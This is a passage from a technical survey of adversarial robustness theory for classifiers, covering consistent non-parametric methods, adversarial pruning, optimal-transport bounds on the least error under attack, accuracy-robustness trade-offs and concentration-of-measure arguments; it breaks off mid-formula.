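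Wang and colleagues left open whether *k* has to grow so fast. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* finds exactly how fast *k* must grow for a different goal, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier. This classifier gives every input the distribution can produce its Bayes-optimal label, and gives any other input the label of the nearest input the distribution can produce. Robustness is measured over a separate region for each input *x*, the points closer to *x* than to any input with the opposite Bayes-optimal label, rather than over a fixed radius. A learner meets this goal if, for regions shrunk by any fixed factor, the share of examples it labels correctly throughout their regions approaches the Bayes-optimal accuracy as the training set grows.

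Inputs close to a boundary get very small regions. In the worked example, the region of the input 0.49 ends at 0.495. The target accuracy is therefore the Bayes-optimal 0.90, rather than the 0.81 possible when an attacker can move every input by 0.05.

This goal is met if *k* grows faster than log *n* while *k*/*n* goes to zero. Slower growth fails on some distributions, for much the same reason as fixed *k* does. For example, if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(*x*) = *x*, the Bayes-optimal label is − for every input below ½. With a million training points and *k* = 138 (ten times log *n*), about 25,000 points lie between 0.4 and 0.425, enough for 181 separate groups of 138 neighbours. Each group has at least a 1% chance of a + majority, so the chance that all of them vote correctly is less than one in six. If *k* stays at ten times log *n*, that chance goes to zero as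 the sample grows. With a larger multiple of log *n*, errors still occur, but closer to ½.

The constants here depend on the dimension. The proof needs *k* to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of subsets that balls can pick out, and that logarithm is about *d* log *n*. For MNIST, log *n* is only 11, but *d* log *n* is about 8,600. This is lower than 22,700 but still more than the number of training images of any one digit.

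### Cleaning the training set

Votes of that size are impractical, so Wang and colleagues also modified the one-nearest-neighbour rule. The rule is robust at an input if a training point with the right label lies close by and all points with the other label are far away. A single wrong label nearby destroys this, and their remedy is to delete some of the training points:

1. For each training point, average the labels of its nearest 3 log(2*n*/δ)/Δ² training points. If the average is more than Δ away from ½, the majority label becomes the point's confident label. Otherwise the point has none.
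2. Mark a training point as safe if its own label matches its confident label and every training point within *r* has the same confident label.
3. Keep all the safe points, and delete as few of the others as possible so that the remaining points with opposite labels are more than *r* apart.
4. Label a new input by the nearest remaining point.

It would be easier to skip the safe points and keep the largest separated subset, but Wang and colleagues don't, because that subset is unstable even for large *n*.

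Their guarantee covers inputs in dense regions where η stays clearly on one side of ½ to a distance slightly greater than *r*. If a safe point lies within τ of such an input, they claim a robustness radius of at least *r* − 2τ. This is too high by a factor of about two. Step 3 allows two training points with opposite labels to be just over *r* apart, and the prediction then changes halfway between them, about *r*/2 from each. The triangle inequality therefore gives a radius of *r*/2 − τ. Requiring a separation of 2*r* in step 3 would raise the radius to nearly *r*.

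They tested the method on three datasets. Halfmoon consists of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test examples. For MNIST, they used 1,000 training and 500 test images each of the digits 1 and 7. The Abalone task is to predict whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years using seven physical measurements, with 500 training and 100 test examples. They set Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, so a confident label on Halfmoon requires more than 95% agreement among 157 neighbours. They compared the method with the plain one-nearest-neighbour rule and with two versions of adversarial training, which add perturbed copies of the training points with their original labels.

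When the attacker knew the classifier, the pruned version had the highest accuracy under attack on Halfmoon and Abalone at every radius. On MNIST it was slightly worse than the others at small radii and better at large ones. Wang and colleagues had predicted this pattern because MNIST has few examples for its dimension. Pruning also slightly lowered ordinary accuracy on MNIST. A classifier that they trained to imitate the pruned one scored 95.4% and agreed with it on 97.6% of the test images, so the pruned one scored at most 97.8%. By the same reasoning, the unpruned one scored at least 98.2%.

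These curves come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds on astuteness. Yang and colleagues showed how to calculate the robustness radius exactly for one nearest neighbour. The inputs closest to a given training point form a cell with flat sides. For every cell with a different label, a standard optimisation routine finds the point nearest to the input under attack, and the distance to the closest of these points is the robustness radius. On the digits 1 and 7, reduced to 25 dimensions, moving an input towards the nearest training point of the other digit changed the label at an average distance of 0.161, more than twice the exact average of 0.070. This simple attack was one of the two that Wang and colleagues used with full knowledge of the classifier, so their MNIST curves probably overstate the classifiers' robustness.

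Yang and colleagues also proposed a simpler cleaning method, Adversarial Pruning. It deletes as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2*r* apart. One can then train any local classifier on the remaining points. To choose which points to delete, the method draws a line between every two training points that have different labels and lie within 2*r* of each other, then looks for the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no lines. For two classes, a matching algorithm finds this set quickly. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, but a simple approximation deletes at most twice as many points as necessary and still separates the classes. The method is a finite-sample version of the search for the *r*-optimal classifier, with counts of training points in place of probabilities.

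They measured the average distance to the nearest error, in maximum change with all features scaled to between 0 and 1, and divided the figure after each defence by the figure before it. A score above 1 means that the classifier became more robust. Four of their nine datasets give a fair picture for one nearest neighbour:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | 2018 pruning | Adversarial Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
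| Halfmoon | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Cancer | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 |

Adversarial training made the classifier less robust on eight of the nine datasets. A likely reason is that it places copies of each example close to the other class, which is the arrangement that pruning removes. The scores cover only test inputs that the classifier gets right, so they leave out any loss of accuracy. They also don't show how small some distances remain. With the same pruning setting, the average distance rises to about 0.16 on Halfmoon but only to about 0.10 on the digits, even after the reduction to 25 dimensions. Pruning's advantage depends on test inputs having training points close by, and the nearest training point is usually further away in higher dimensions.

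### Which local methods are r-consistent

With or without data cleaning, a method can be trusted in the long run only if it is *r*-consistent, meaning that as the sample grows, its astuteness at a radius *r* − γ, slightly below *r*, is at least *A*\* in the limit. An *r*-consistent algorithm has no algorithm shortfall, apart from the small allowance γ in the radius.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study classifiers that take a weighted vote. At an input *x*, training example *i* has a weight *wᵢ*(*x*) that may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels, and the weights add up to 1. For *k* nearest neighbours, the *k* closest examples each have weight 1/*k* and the rest have none. In 1977, Charles Stone gave three conditions under which such a vote reaches Bayes-optimal accuracy as the training set grows. The total weight on examples further than any fixed distance from a random input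 must go to zero, which keeps the vote local. The largest single weight must also go to zero, so that the vote averages out wrong labels. The third, a technical condition, limits the total influence of any one example.

When the data are *r*-separated, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri need only the requirement of locality, but in a stronger form. For all distances 0 < *a* < *b*,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B(X,a)}\;\sum_i w_i(x')\,\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i,x')>b\big]\Big]=0.$$

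This condition concerns the vote at the worst point within *a* of the random input *X*, which is the point an attacker would choose, whereas Stone's concerns the vote at *X* itself. To see why it suffices, let *a* = *r* − γ and *b* = *r*. An attacker moves *X* to some *x′* at most *r* − γ away. Any training example within *r* of *x′* is less than 2*r* from *X*, so it belongs to the same class as *X*. Almost all the weight lies on such examples, so the vote is correct. Averaging is unnecessary because separated classes have no wrong labels.

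Nearest neighbours meet the condition whenever *k*/*n* goes to zero, even with *k* = 1. With enough data, *k* training points lie very close to *X*, and therefore within slightly more than *a* of any *x′* that the attacker can reach. The *k* nearest neighbours of *x′* must also lie within that distance.

The histogram rule meets the conditions of Stone's theorem but is not robust. In the example on the line, its accuracy tends to 1, but its astuteness at radius 0.1 stays at 0.8, because an attacker can push + inputs into the empty cell between the classes, which is labelled − by default. The rule keeps halving any cell that contains too many training points, so it first cuts at 0.5 and 0.25 and never divides the empty cell between them. If empty cells instead took the label of the nearest training point, the decision boundary would move to 0.375 and the astuteness would rise to 1.

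Whether a kernel classifier is robust depends on how quickly its weights fall with distance. Suppose that 1% of the examples sit at −1 with the label −, the other 99% sit at +1 with the label +, and the weight falls as the inverse square of the distance. As the kernel narrows with growing *n*, the classifier labels both positions correctly. An attacker with *r* = 0.3 can move an input from −1 to −0.7, which is 0.3 from the − examples and 1.7 from the + examples. Each − example now has about 32 times the weight of a + example, but + examples are 99 times as common, so their total weight is greater and the classifier labels the input +. With a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall faster than any power of the distance, this ratio would grow without limit as the kernel narrowed, and the classifier would eventually label the input −. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove *r*-consistency on separated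 data for all kernels that fall this fast.

An experiment in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* shows the same contrast on noisy data. The inputs lie on circles, and 20% of the labels are wrong. With an exponential kernel, astuteness approached 0.8, the best possible, for regions of three different sizes. With a polynomial kernel, accuracy also converged but astuteness did not, and astuteness was lower for larger regions. Each measurement averages three trials of only 20 test inputs, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

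If the classes overlap or some labels are wrong, nearest neighbours needs Adversarial Pruning. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that pruning followed by *k* nearest neighbours is *r*-consistent on every distribution, again provided only that *k*/*n* goes to zero. In the worked example, pruning removes nearly all the wrong labels and opens a gap of width 0.1 around the threshold. One nearest neighbour then switches somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55, and its astuteness approaches 0.81 instead of zero. Where the gap opens depends on the random sample, which is the instability that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid. This doesn't reduce astuteness, because all switches in that range are equally astute.

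Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested nearest neighbours and the histogram rule on crescents with enough noise to make the classes overlap. They pruned at *r* = 0.1 and measured astuteness at 0.09. Nearest neighbours approached 0.8 and the histogram rule approached 0.7. Because pruned nearest neighbours are *r*-consistent, their limit should be close to *A*\*. The gap of 0.2 between their astuteness and 1 is then a distribution shortfall, and the further 0.1 that the histogram rule loses is an algorithm shortfall.

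### How much of the blame falls on the algorithm

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that, for non-parametric methods, "it is mostly the training algorithms that are responsible" for adversarial examples. This is right for separated data. The distribution allows an astuteness of 1, the sample is unlimited, and changing only the algorithm raises astuteness from 0.8 to 1. The conclusion fits the noisy crescents less well, because the distribution shortfall there is about twice the histogram rule's algorithm shortfall. Whether the algorithms are mostly responsible therefore depends on whether different classes seldom lie very close together in real data, which Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri assert but do not test.

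Their theorems also concern unlimited samples and give no rate of convergence, so they leave out the third cause. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, supply a rate. They measure how far a classifier's error under attack exceeds the Bayes-optimal error without an attack, and find the smallest excess that any learner can guarantee over a whole family of distributions. Suppose that η has a bounded slope, and that the probability of inputs with η within *t* of ½ is at most proportional to *t*. The smallest guaranteed excess is then, up to constant factors,

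$$n^{-2/(2+d)}+r.$$

The term with *n* is the error due to having a finite sample. The other term remains even when the learner knows the distribution exactly. The formula has no term for the algorithm because it describes the best algorithm. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) obtains the same kind of sum for predicting numbers instead of labels.

The formula also implies that halving the sample term takes 2.8 times as many examples in one dimension, 64 times as many in ten dimensions, and 2³⁹³ times as many in 784. No algorithm can avoid that growth for a family of distributions this broad, though the family assumes that inputs are spread over the whole space, which images are not. The best learner also has to smooth over a much larger distance than the size of the attack suggests. In this case Zhang and colleagues average over a distance of order √*r*, which is 0.1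 for an attack of 0.01, ignoring constants. In regression a distance of order *r* is enough.

Much of this does not carry over to neural networks. Every theorem on weighted votes requires distant training examples to lose their influence. In a network, all the examples adjust the same parameters, which determine the output everywhere, even far from any data. The definition of a network does not require it to classify an input between the classes as nearest neighbours would.

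The remedies do not transfer well either. Pruning deletes only points that lie close to a different class. According to UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers* (2020), a blog post by the group that developed the method, many sets of natural images and sounds are already *r*-separated. Pruning would delete nothing from such data, so a network trained on it afterwards would be unchanged. Adversarial training makes networks more robust but usually harms nearest neighbours. This may be because networks fit parameters by minimising a loss and nearest neighbours do not. Kernel machines compare inputs by distance, much as kernel classifiers do, but they also fit parameters. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) estimated the smallest successful perturbation for each input and found that adversarially trained kernel machines were the most robust of the models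 compared. The theory of local methods cannot establish whether robust networks also converge to the *r*-optimal classifier, a question Yang and colleagues raised.

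## The data distribution as a cause: when no classifier can be robust

No learning algorithm can raise astuteness above *A*\*, the astuteness of the *r*-optimal classifier. Finding *A*\* means choosing a region for each label, with the regions at least 2*r* apart. Such regions are easy to propose, but it is hard to tell whether better ones exist. In 2019, two groups solved this problem for two classes by turning it into a question about pairs of inputs.

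### Pairs that no classifier can get right

If an input of class + and an input of class − lie within 2*r* of each other, the point halfway between them is within *r* of both, so an attacker can move either input there. Any label a classifier gives that point will be wrong for one of the two inputs.

Counting all the inputs with such a conflict would overstate how many a classifier must fail on. Suppose that *r* = 1 and that the data are eight equally likely inputs on a line, with class + at 1, 5.5, 12 and 20 and class − at 4, 6, 7 and 13. The input at 5.5 conflicts with those at 4, 6 and 7, and the input at 12 conflicts with the one at 13, so six of the eight inputs conflict with another. The pairs (5.5, 6) and (12, 13) share no input, so every classifier fails on at least two inputs. A classifier that answers − from 3 to 8 and from 12 to 14, and + everywhere else, fails only at 5.5 and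 12. Therefore *A*\* = 0.75.

When there are two classes and finitely many equally likely inputs, the largest number of conflicting pairs with no input in common equals the smallest number of inputs whose removal ends every conflict, by König's theorem on graphs. Adversarial Pruning deletes such a smallest set. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest remaining input is then astute on all the remaining inputs.

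### The optimal-transport formula

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended the argument to any two equally common classes, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof. A continuous distribution has no list of inputs to pair off, so they use a coupling instead. A coupling of two classes is a joint distribution of two inputs, *X*₊ and *X*₋, in which each input on its own follows the distribution of its class. It may divide the probability at one input among several partners. Let a pair cost 1 if its members are more than 2*r* apart and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be the lowest average cost of any coupling:

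$$C=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\Pr\big[d(X_+,X_-)>2r\big],\qquad 1-A^*=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

The least possible error under attack, 1 − *A*\*, is the distribution shortfall. In the eight-point example, the minimum-cost pairing matches 5.5 with 6 and 12 with 13 at no cost, and the other two pairs cost 1 each. So *C* = ½ and the least error is ¼, as before. Pairing the inputs in order from left to right would give a higher cost of ¾.

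Half of the proof repeats the argument about pairs. In any coupling, a classifier can be astute on at most one member of a conflicting pair and at most two members of any other pair. The shares of the two classes on which it is astute therefore add up to at most 1 + *C*, and its astuteness is half that sum. For the other half, Pydi and Jog use a theorem of Strassen, by which *C* is also the largest value of

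$$P_+(S)-P_-(S^{2r})$$

over closed sets *S* of inputs. *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the distributions of the two classes, and *S*²ʳ contains every point within 2*r* of *S*. Given the best set *S*, label everything within *r* of it + and everything else −. This classifier is astute on all + inputs in *S*, and it fails on a − input only if that input lies within 2*r* of *S*. Its astuteness is at least (1 + *C*)/2, so the bound is exact.

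In the earlier worked example, with evenly spread inputs, 10% wrong labels and *r* = 0.05, the best *S* is the set of inputs above 0.55. It contains 81% of class 1, and 19% of class 0 lies within 0.1 of it, so *C* = 0.62. The least possible error is therefore 0.19, which equals the distribution shortfall found before.

At *r* = 0 the formula gives the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier. As *r* grows, more pairs conflict and *C* falls. *C* reaches zero when some coupling puts every pair within 2*r*, and then no classifier does better than a constant one. A cruder bound uses only the average distance between paired points. If that average is *r* for some coupling, at most half of its pairs can be more than 2*r* apart, so the lowest possible error is at least a quarter.

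All this depends on the convention that a perturbed input keeps the label of the original. Pydi and Jog contrast it with a definition that judges the classifier by the true label at the perturbed point. Under this definition, if labels have no noise, the true labelling rule makes no errors at any radius, so a robust classifier always exists. A low *A*\* may therefore mean only that *r* is large enough for a perturbation to change the input's true label.

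### Two Gaussian classes

For some distributions, *C* has a simple formula. Let class + be a round Gaussian cloud with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every direction, let class − be the same cloud around −μ, and measure perturbations by Euclidean distance. The Bayes-optimal classifier divides the space by the plane halfway between the means. An attacker does best to push each input straight towards the plane, which raises the error from Φ(−‖μ‖/σ) to

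$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|\mu\|-r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*.

No other classifier does better when *r* is less than ‖μ‖. Suppose the attacker moves every + input by *r* towards the other class and every − input by *r* in the opposite direction. The inputs that reach the classifier then come from two Gaussians whose means are only ‖μ‖ − *r* from the plane. Even the best classifier for these shifted classes has the error in the formula. For means 3σ from the plane, the figures are:

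| Size of perturbation | Least error under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% |
| σ | 2.3% |
| 2σ | 15.9% |
| 3σ or more | 50% |

The formula does not depend on the dimension. The same plane is also optimal at every radius up to ‖μ‖, so the most accurate classifier is also the most astute. The gap between its astuteness and 1 is therefore entirely a distribution shortfall.

This agreement fails when the attacker's distance does not match the shape of the classes. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of round Gaussians under the maximum-change distance. The attacker can reduce every coordinate of the mean μ by up to *r*, which cancels any coordinate smaller than *r*. Suppose that σ = 1 and that μ has one coordinate of 2 and a hundred coordinates of 0.3. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses all 101 coordinates and has an error of 0.016%. At *r* = 0.4 the attacker can cancel the hundred small coordinates,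 so the *r*-optimal classifier uses only the large one. Its error is 2.3% without an attack and 5.5% under attack, while the Bayes-optimal classifier's error rises to 48% under attack.

### Whether an optimal classifier exists and is unique

One can find the Bayes-optimal classifier by considering each input separately. This doesn't work for an *r*-optimal classifier, because how good a label is at one point depends on the labels everywhere within *r* of it. It is also not obvious that an *r*-optimal classifier exists, since errors could get arbitrarily close to a lower limit without any classifier reaching it, just as 1/*x*² gets arbitrarily close to zero.

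Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that some classifier attains the minimum adversarial error for two classes and perturbations in any norm, provided that at least one class has a probability density. They added this condition in a correction to the published paper. Their proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose errors approach the minimum, extracts a subsequence whose vulnerable regions converge, and shows that its limit attains the minimum. They also prove that, for some optimal classifier, every point in the + region belongs to a ball of radius *r* labelled entirely +, so the region has no thin spikes or slivers.

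With three classes, the best response to an attack may be to answer at random. If one input of each class sits at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9*r*, any two of them conflict, so an ordinary classifier can be astute on only one and has an error of at least two thirds. But no point is within *r* of all three, so a classifier that picks at random between the two classes that could have produced a perturbed input is wrong only half the time. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) has a three-class example with a randomised optimal classifier, and notes that with two classes an ordinary classifier is always enough. In the same example, the least error jumps from one third to two thirds as one class moves an arbitrarily small distance. Such jumps make *A*\* hard to estimate at a single radius from an approximate distribution.

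Optimal classifiers can also tie. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* treats two of them as equivalent if one can relabel the points on which they disagree in any pattern and still have an optimal classifier. The optimal classifier is unique in this sense if all the optimal ones are equivalent. In the worked example, switches at 0.45 and 0.55 are both optimal but not equivalent, because fine stripes of alternating labels between them would lower astuteness from 0.81 to 0.72. Uniqueness varies widely among distributions on a line:

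| Distribution | When the optimal classifier is unique |
|---|---|
| Equally common Gaussians with equal variances | While *r* is less than half the distance between the means |
| Gaussians with the same mean, where the narrower has the higher peak | At every radius |
| Two classes with opposite linear slopes, one twice as common | At every radius but one, about 0.22 |
| Evenly spread inputs with constant label noise on each side of a threshold | At no radius above zero |

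Frank's theorem on convex substitutes for the error requires this kind of uniqueness. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states the theorem for a class of losses that includes the convex ones. Frank leaves open which well-behaved distributions have a unique optimum.

Even equivalent classifiers can differ in ordinary accuracy. Suppose that 10% of the data are −, spread evenly within ¼ of zero, and the rest are +, spread evenly over the remainder of the interval from −1 to 1. At *r* = ⅛, always answering + is optimal, with an astuteness of 0.9. Answering − within ⅛ of zero gives the same astuteness but halves the ordinary error, from 10% to 5%. (*A Notion of Uniqueness* prints a gain of about a fifth, which is more than the whole − class.)

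The same paper derives a condition for where the boundary lies. Suppose the + region begins at *b* and extends to the right. Moving *b* slightly to the right loses some + inputs near *b* + *r* and regains some − inputs near *b* − *r*. At an optimum the two effects balance:

$$p_+(b+r)=p_-(b-r),$$

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the densities of the classes. Without an attacker, the condition reduces to equal densities at *b*.

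The balance point can be far from the Bayes-optimal boundary. Take two equally common Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns inputs within 1.36 of the mean to the narrow class. If an attacker can move inputs by up to *r* = 0.5, the distance that minimizes error under attack is 2.35, so the boundary moves by about 2*r*. This raises ordinary error from 34% to 39% but lowers error under attack from 52%, which is worse than a constant classifier's 50%, to 46%.

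For small attacks the shift is usually modest. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves, in any dimension, that the gap between the two classifiers is at most proportional to *r* if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth and the densities satisfy a non-degeneracy condition. On a line, *A Notion of Uniqueness* bounds the loss of ordinary accuracy by 4*rMK* when each endpoint moves by at most *r*, where *M* is the number of intervals labelled + and *K* is the highest density of either class. This bound guarantees a small trade-off only when the attack is much smaller than the scale on which the labels change. For the sine wave, with twenty + intervals and *r* = 0.1, the bound is 8, which is uninformative because an accuracy loss cannot exceed 1.

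### Low astuteness for every classifier, or only for the most accurate

Arguments that blame the distribution often merge two different claims. One is that no robust classifier exists, so *A*\* itself is low. The other is that the Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile although a somewhat less accurate classifier is robust. Either can be true without the other, and both can hold together:

| Distribution and radius | Accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier | Its astuteness | *A*\* |
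|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussians, Euclidean distance, *r* = 2σ | 99.9% | 84% | 84% |
| One large and a hundred small coordinates, *r* = 0.4 | 99.98% | 52% | 94.5% |
| Sine wave, *r* = 0.1 | 82% | 0% | 50% |

In the top row, perfect robustness is impossible, but robustness doesn't require giving up any accuracy. In the middle row, giving up about two points of accuracy raises astuteness by more than forty points. For the sine wave, perfect robustness is impossible and robustness also requires giving up some accuracy.

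A theorem in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang et al., 2026) helps explain when accuracy and robustness trade off. Up to constant factors, the gap between a classifier's error under attack and the Bayes-optimal error without an attack equals the ordinary accuracy it gives up plus the probability that an input lies within *r* of the classifier's decision boundary. Inputs this close to the boundary widen the gap because the attacker can always cause an error there, while the Bayes-optimal classifier without an attack would be right at least half the time. Giving up accuracy reduces error under attack when moving or removing a boundary protects more inputs than it mislabels.

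### A distribution with a provable trade-off

The best-known argument for a trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their distribution rests on four premises:

1. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. One feature is strong but imperfect. It equals *y* with probability *p*, say 0.95, and −*y* otherwise.
3. There are *d* weak features, each an independent Gaussian with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is about 3/√*d*.
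4. The attacker can change every feature by up to *r*, where *r* is at least 2η but less than 1.

With *d* = 10,000, the mean η is 0.03. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The attacker can shift each weak feature by 2η = 0.06 against the label, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have for the opposite label. This shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, which would take a shift of more than 1.

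Any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has an astuteness of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

This is because a very accurate classifier must follow the weak features on most of the inputs whose strong feature is wrong, which make up a share 1 − *p* of the data. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right, the result looks like one of these inputs, so the classifier usually follows the weak features again, which now point to the wrong class. Let *e*₁ be the classifier's error rate where the strong feature is right and *e*₂ its error rate where the strong feature is wrong. Its ordinary error is *pe*₁ + (1 − *p*)*e*₂, and its accuracy under this attack is (1 − *p*)*e*₁ + *pe*₂. Since *p* is at least ½, the accuracy under attack is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times the ordinary error.

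For *p* = 0.95 the factor is 19. An accuracy of 99% limits astuteness to 19%, and an accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature.

Little of this vulnerability is unavoidable, according to the transport formula. Conflicting inputs must agree on the strong feature, because its two values are 2 apart and *r* is less than 1. At most 5% of each class can be paired in this way at the value +1 and another 5% at −1, so *C* = 0.9, *A*\* = 0.95 and the distribution shortfall is only 0.05. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on the whole distribution, with slightly larger η, has more than 99% accuracy and less than 1% astuteness. Minimising the loss under attack instead gives 95% for both. The algorithm shortfall is therefore at least 0.94, because ordinary training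 optimises the wrong objective. The distribution makes the two objectives conflict, but it does not prevent robustness.

### The objection from separated classes

Yang and colleagues object that the trade-off disappears when the classes are *r*-separated, because some classifier then has an astuteness of 1 and therefore perfect accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues' distribution is not separated, because the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label and the Gaussian features can take any value. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in four image datasets were separated at the usual attack radii, apart from a few noisy examples. They conclude that the trade-off in neural networks is not intrinsic.

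The mathematics is correct, but separation in a sample is weak evidence of separation in the distribution. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test, even though that distribution has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With 10,000 weak features, two examples with opposite labels usually differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, but they conflict only if they differ by no more than 0.12 in every feature. No sample of practical size would contain a conflicting pair. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Their conclusion also requires assuming that the samples represent the full range of inputs.

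The classes also don't have to be separated to avoid a trade-off between accuracy and astuteness. The round Gaussians overlap everywhere, yet the most accurate classifier for them is also the most astute.

A constructed distribution cannot show that photographs behave the same way, and Tsipras and colleagues say that in constructing theirs they implicitly assume that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. They also tested real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, with perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel. On the training images, ordinary training gave 98.4% accuracy and 13.7% under attack, while adversarial training gave 94.1% and 76.1%. This trade-off among linear classifiers need not hold for other kinds of classifier on the same distribution. On the harder task of classifying all ten digits, with the same perturbation limit, adversarial training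 of a convolutional network lowered test accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%, and the network kept 92.9% accuracy under attack.

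## Do high dimension and real image data force vulnerability?

Results on constructed distributions cannot establish whether a robust classifier is possible for photographs. A more general argument against one relies only on the number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, almost every point can lie close to any set that is not vanishingly small. If this held for classes of images, no classifier could be astute, and the distribution shortfall would be close to 1 whatever the sample and the algorithm.

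### The argument from concentration of measure

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Take a sphere of radius 1, colour half of it, and then also colour every point within ε of that half, measured along the surface. On an ordinary globe with ε = 0.05, the coloured share grows from 50% to 52.5%. In *n* dimensions it grows to at least

$$1-\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

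a bound used by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* With *n* = 3,072, a step of 0.05 colours at least 98.6% of the sphere, and a step of 0.1 leaves out fewer than one point in seven million. Two random points on this sphere are about 1.4 apart, so both steps are short. The effect arises because the squared coordinates of each point add up to 1, which makes a typical coordinate only about 1/√*n*, or 0.018. Whichever direction one calls north, almost all points lie close to the equator.

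By the isoperimetric inequality, the set of a given size that grows most slowly on the sphere is a round cap, which is a half-sphere when the set covers half the sphere. Suppose the coloured set is the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If they cover 1% of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of all inputs lie within 0.042 of an error and 99% lie within 0.084. If the error rate is only one in a million, at least half of all inputs still lie within 0.086 of an error, about twice the distance for a 1% error rate.

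Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Adversarial Spheres* for a synthetic task whose two classes lie on concentric spheres. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended it to every distribution that concentrates strongly enough. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the uniform distribution on a cube is one of these.

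Both results require the classifier to make some errors before any attack. On the concentric spheres, a classifier with its threshold halfway between the two radii makes none, and it stays right under every perturbation shorter than half the gap. Mahloujifar and colleagues also judge the classifier by the true label of the perturbed input, so a classifier without errors is always safe. Their argument therefore puts no limit on *A*\*. It shows how a small ordinary error can become a large error under attack. Whatever caused the ordinary error, perhaps a small sample or a poor algorithm, then also causes the vulnerability.

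Noisy copies of an image are certain to be concentrated, whatever the distribution of photographs looks like, because adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value produces a Gaussian cloud. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to such clouds. Half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets in a Gaussian cloud, so if a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. By comparison, the noise itself has a length of about 55σ in 3,072 dimensions. With σ = 0.1, at least half the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, which is less than half of RobustBench's Euclidean limit of 0.5. Here too, the conclusion applies only if the classifier makes errors, and the distribution does not force it to make them.

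### A version that needs no errors

Shafahi and colleagues remove the requirement. Suppose a classifier gives the label *c* to at most half of the sphere, which is true of every label except possibly one. The other labels then cover at least half of the sphere, so almost every point, including almost every point labelled *c*, lies within a short step of a point with another label. The general pattern, summarised in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), is that however one divides a sphere, a ball or a cube into a few sizeable parts, most points have a near neighbour in another part.

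To pass from points on the sphere to examples of class *c*, one needs to know how densely the class can crowd into the few safe places. Let *V* be the highest density of the class, as a multiple of the uniform density. A random example of the class is then misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

$$1-V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

If two classes each cover one half of the sphere evenly, *V* is 2, and the probability is at least 97% at ε = 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions. This bound holds even for a perfectly accurate classifier. With *V* = 1,000, the probability is still at least 99% at ε = 0.085.

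The premise about density looks mild and is in fact very strong. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube of images with values between 0 and 1. For Euclidean distance, the probability is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

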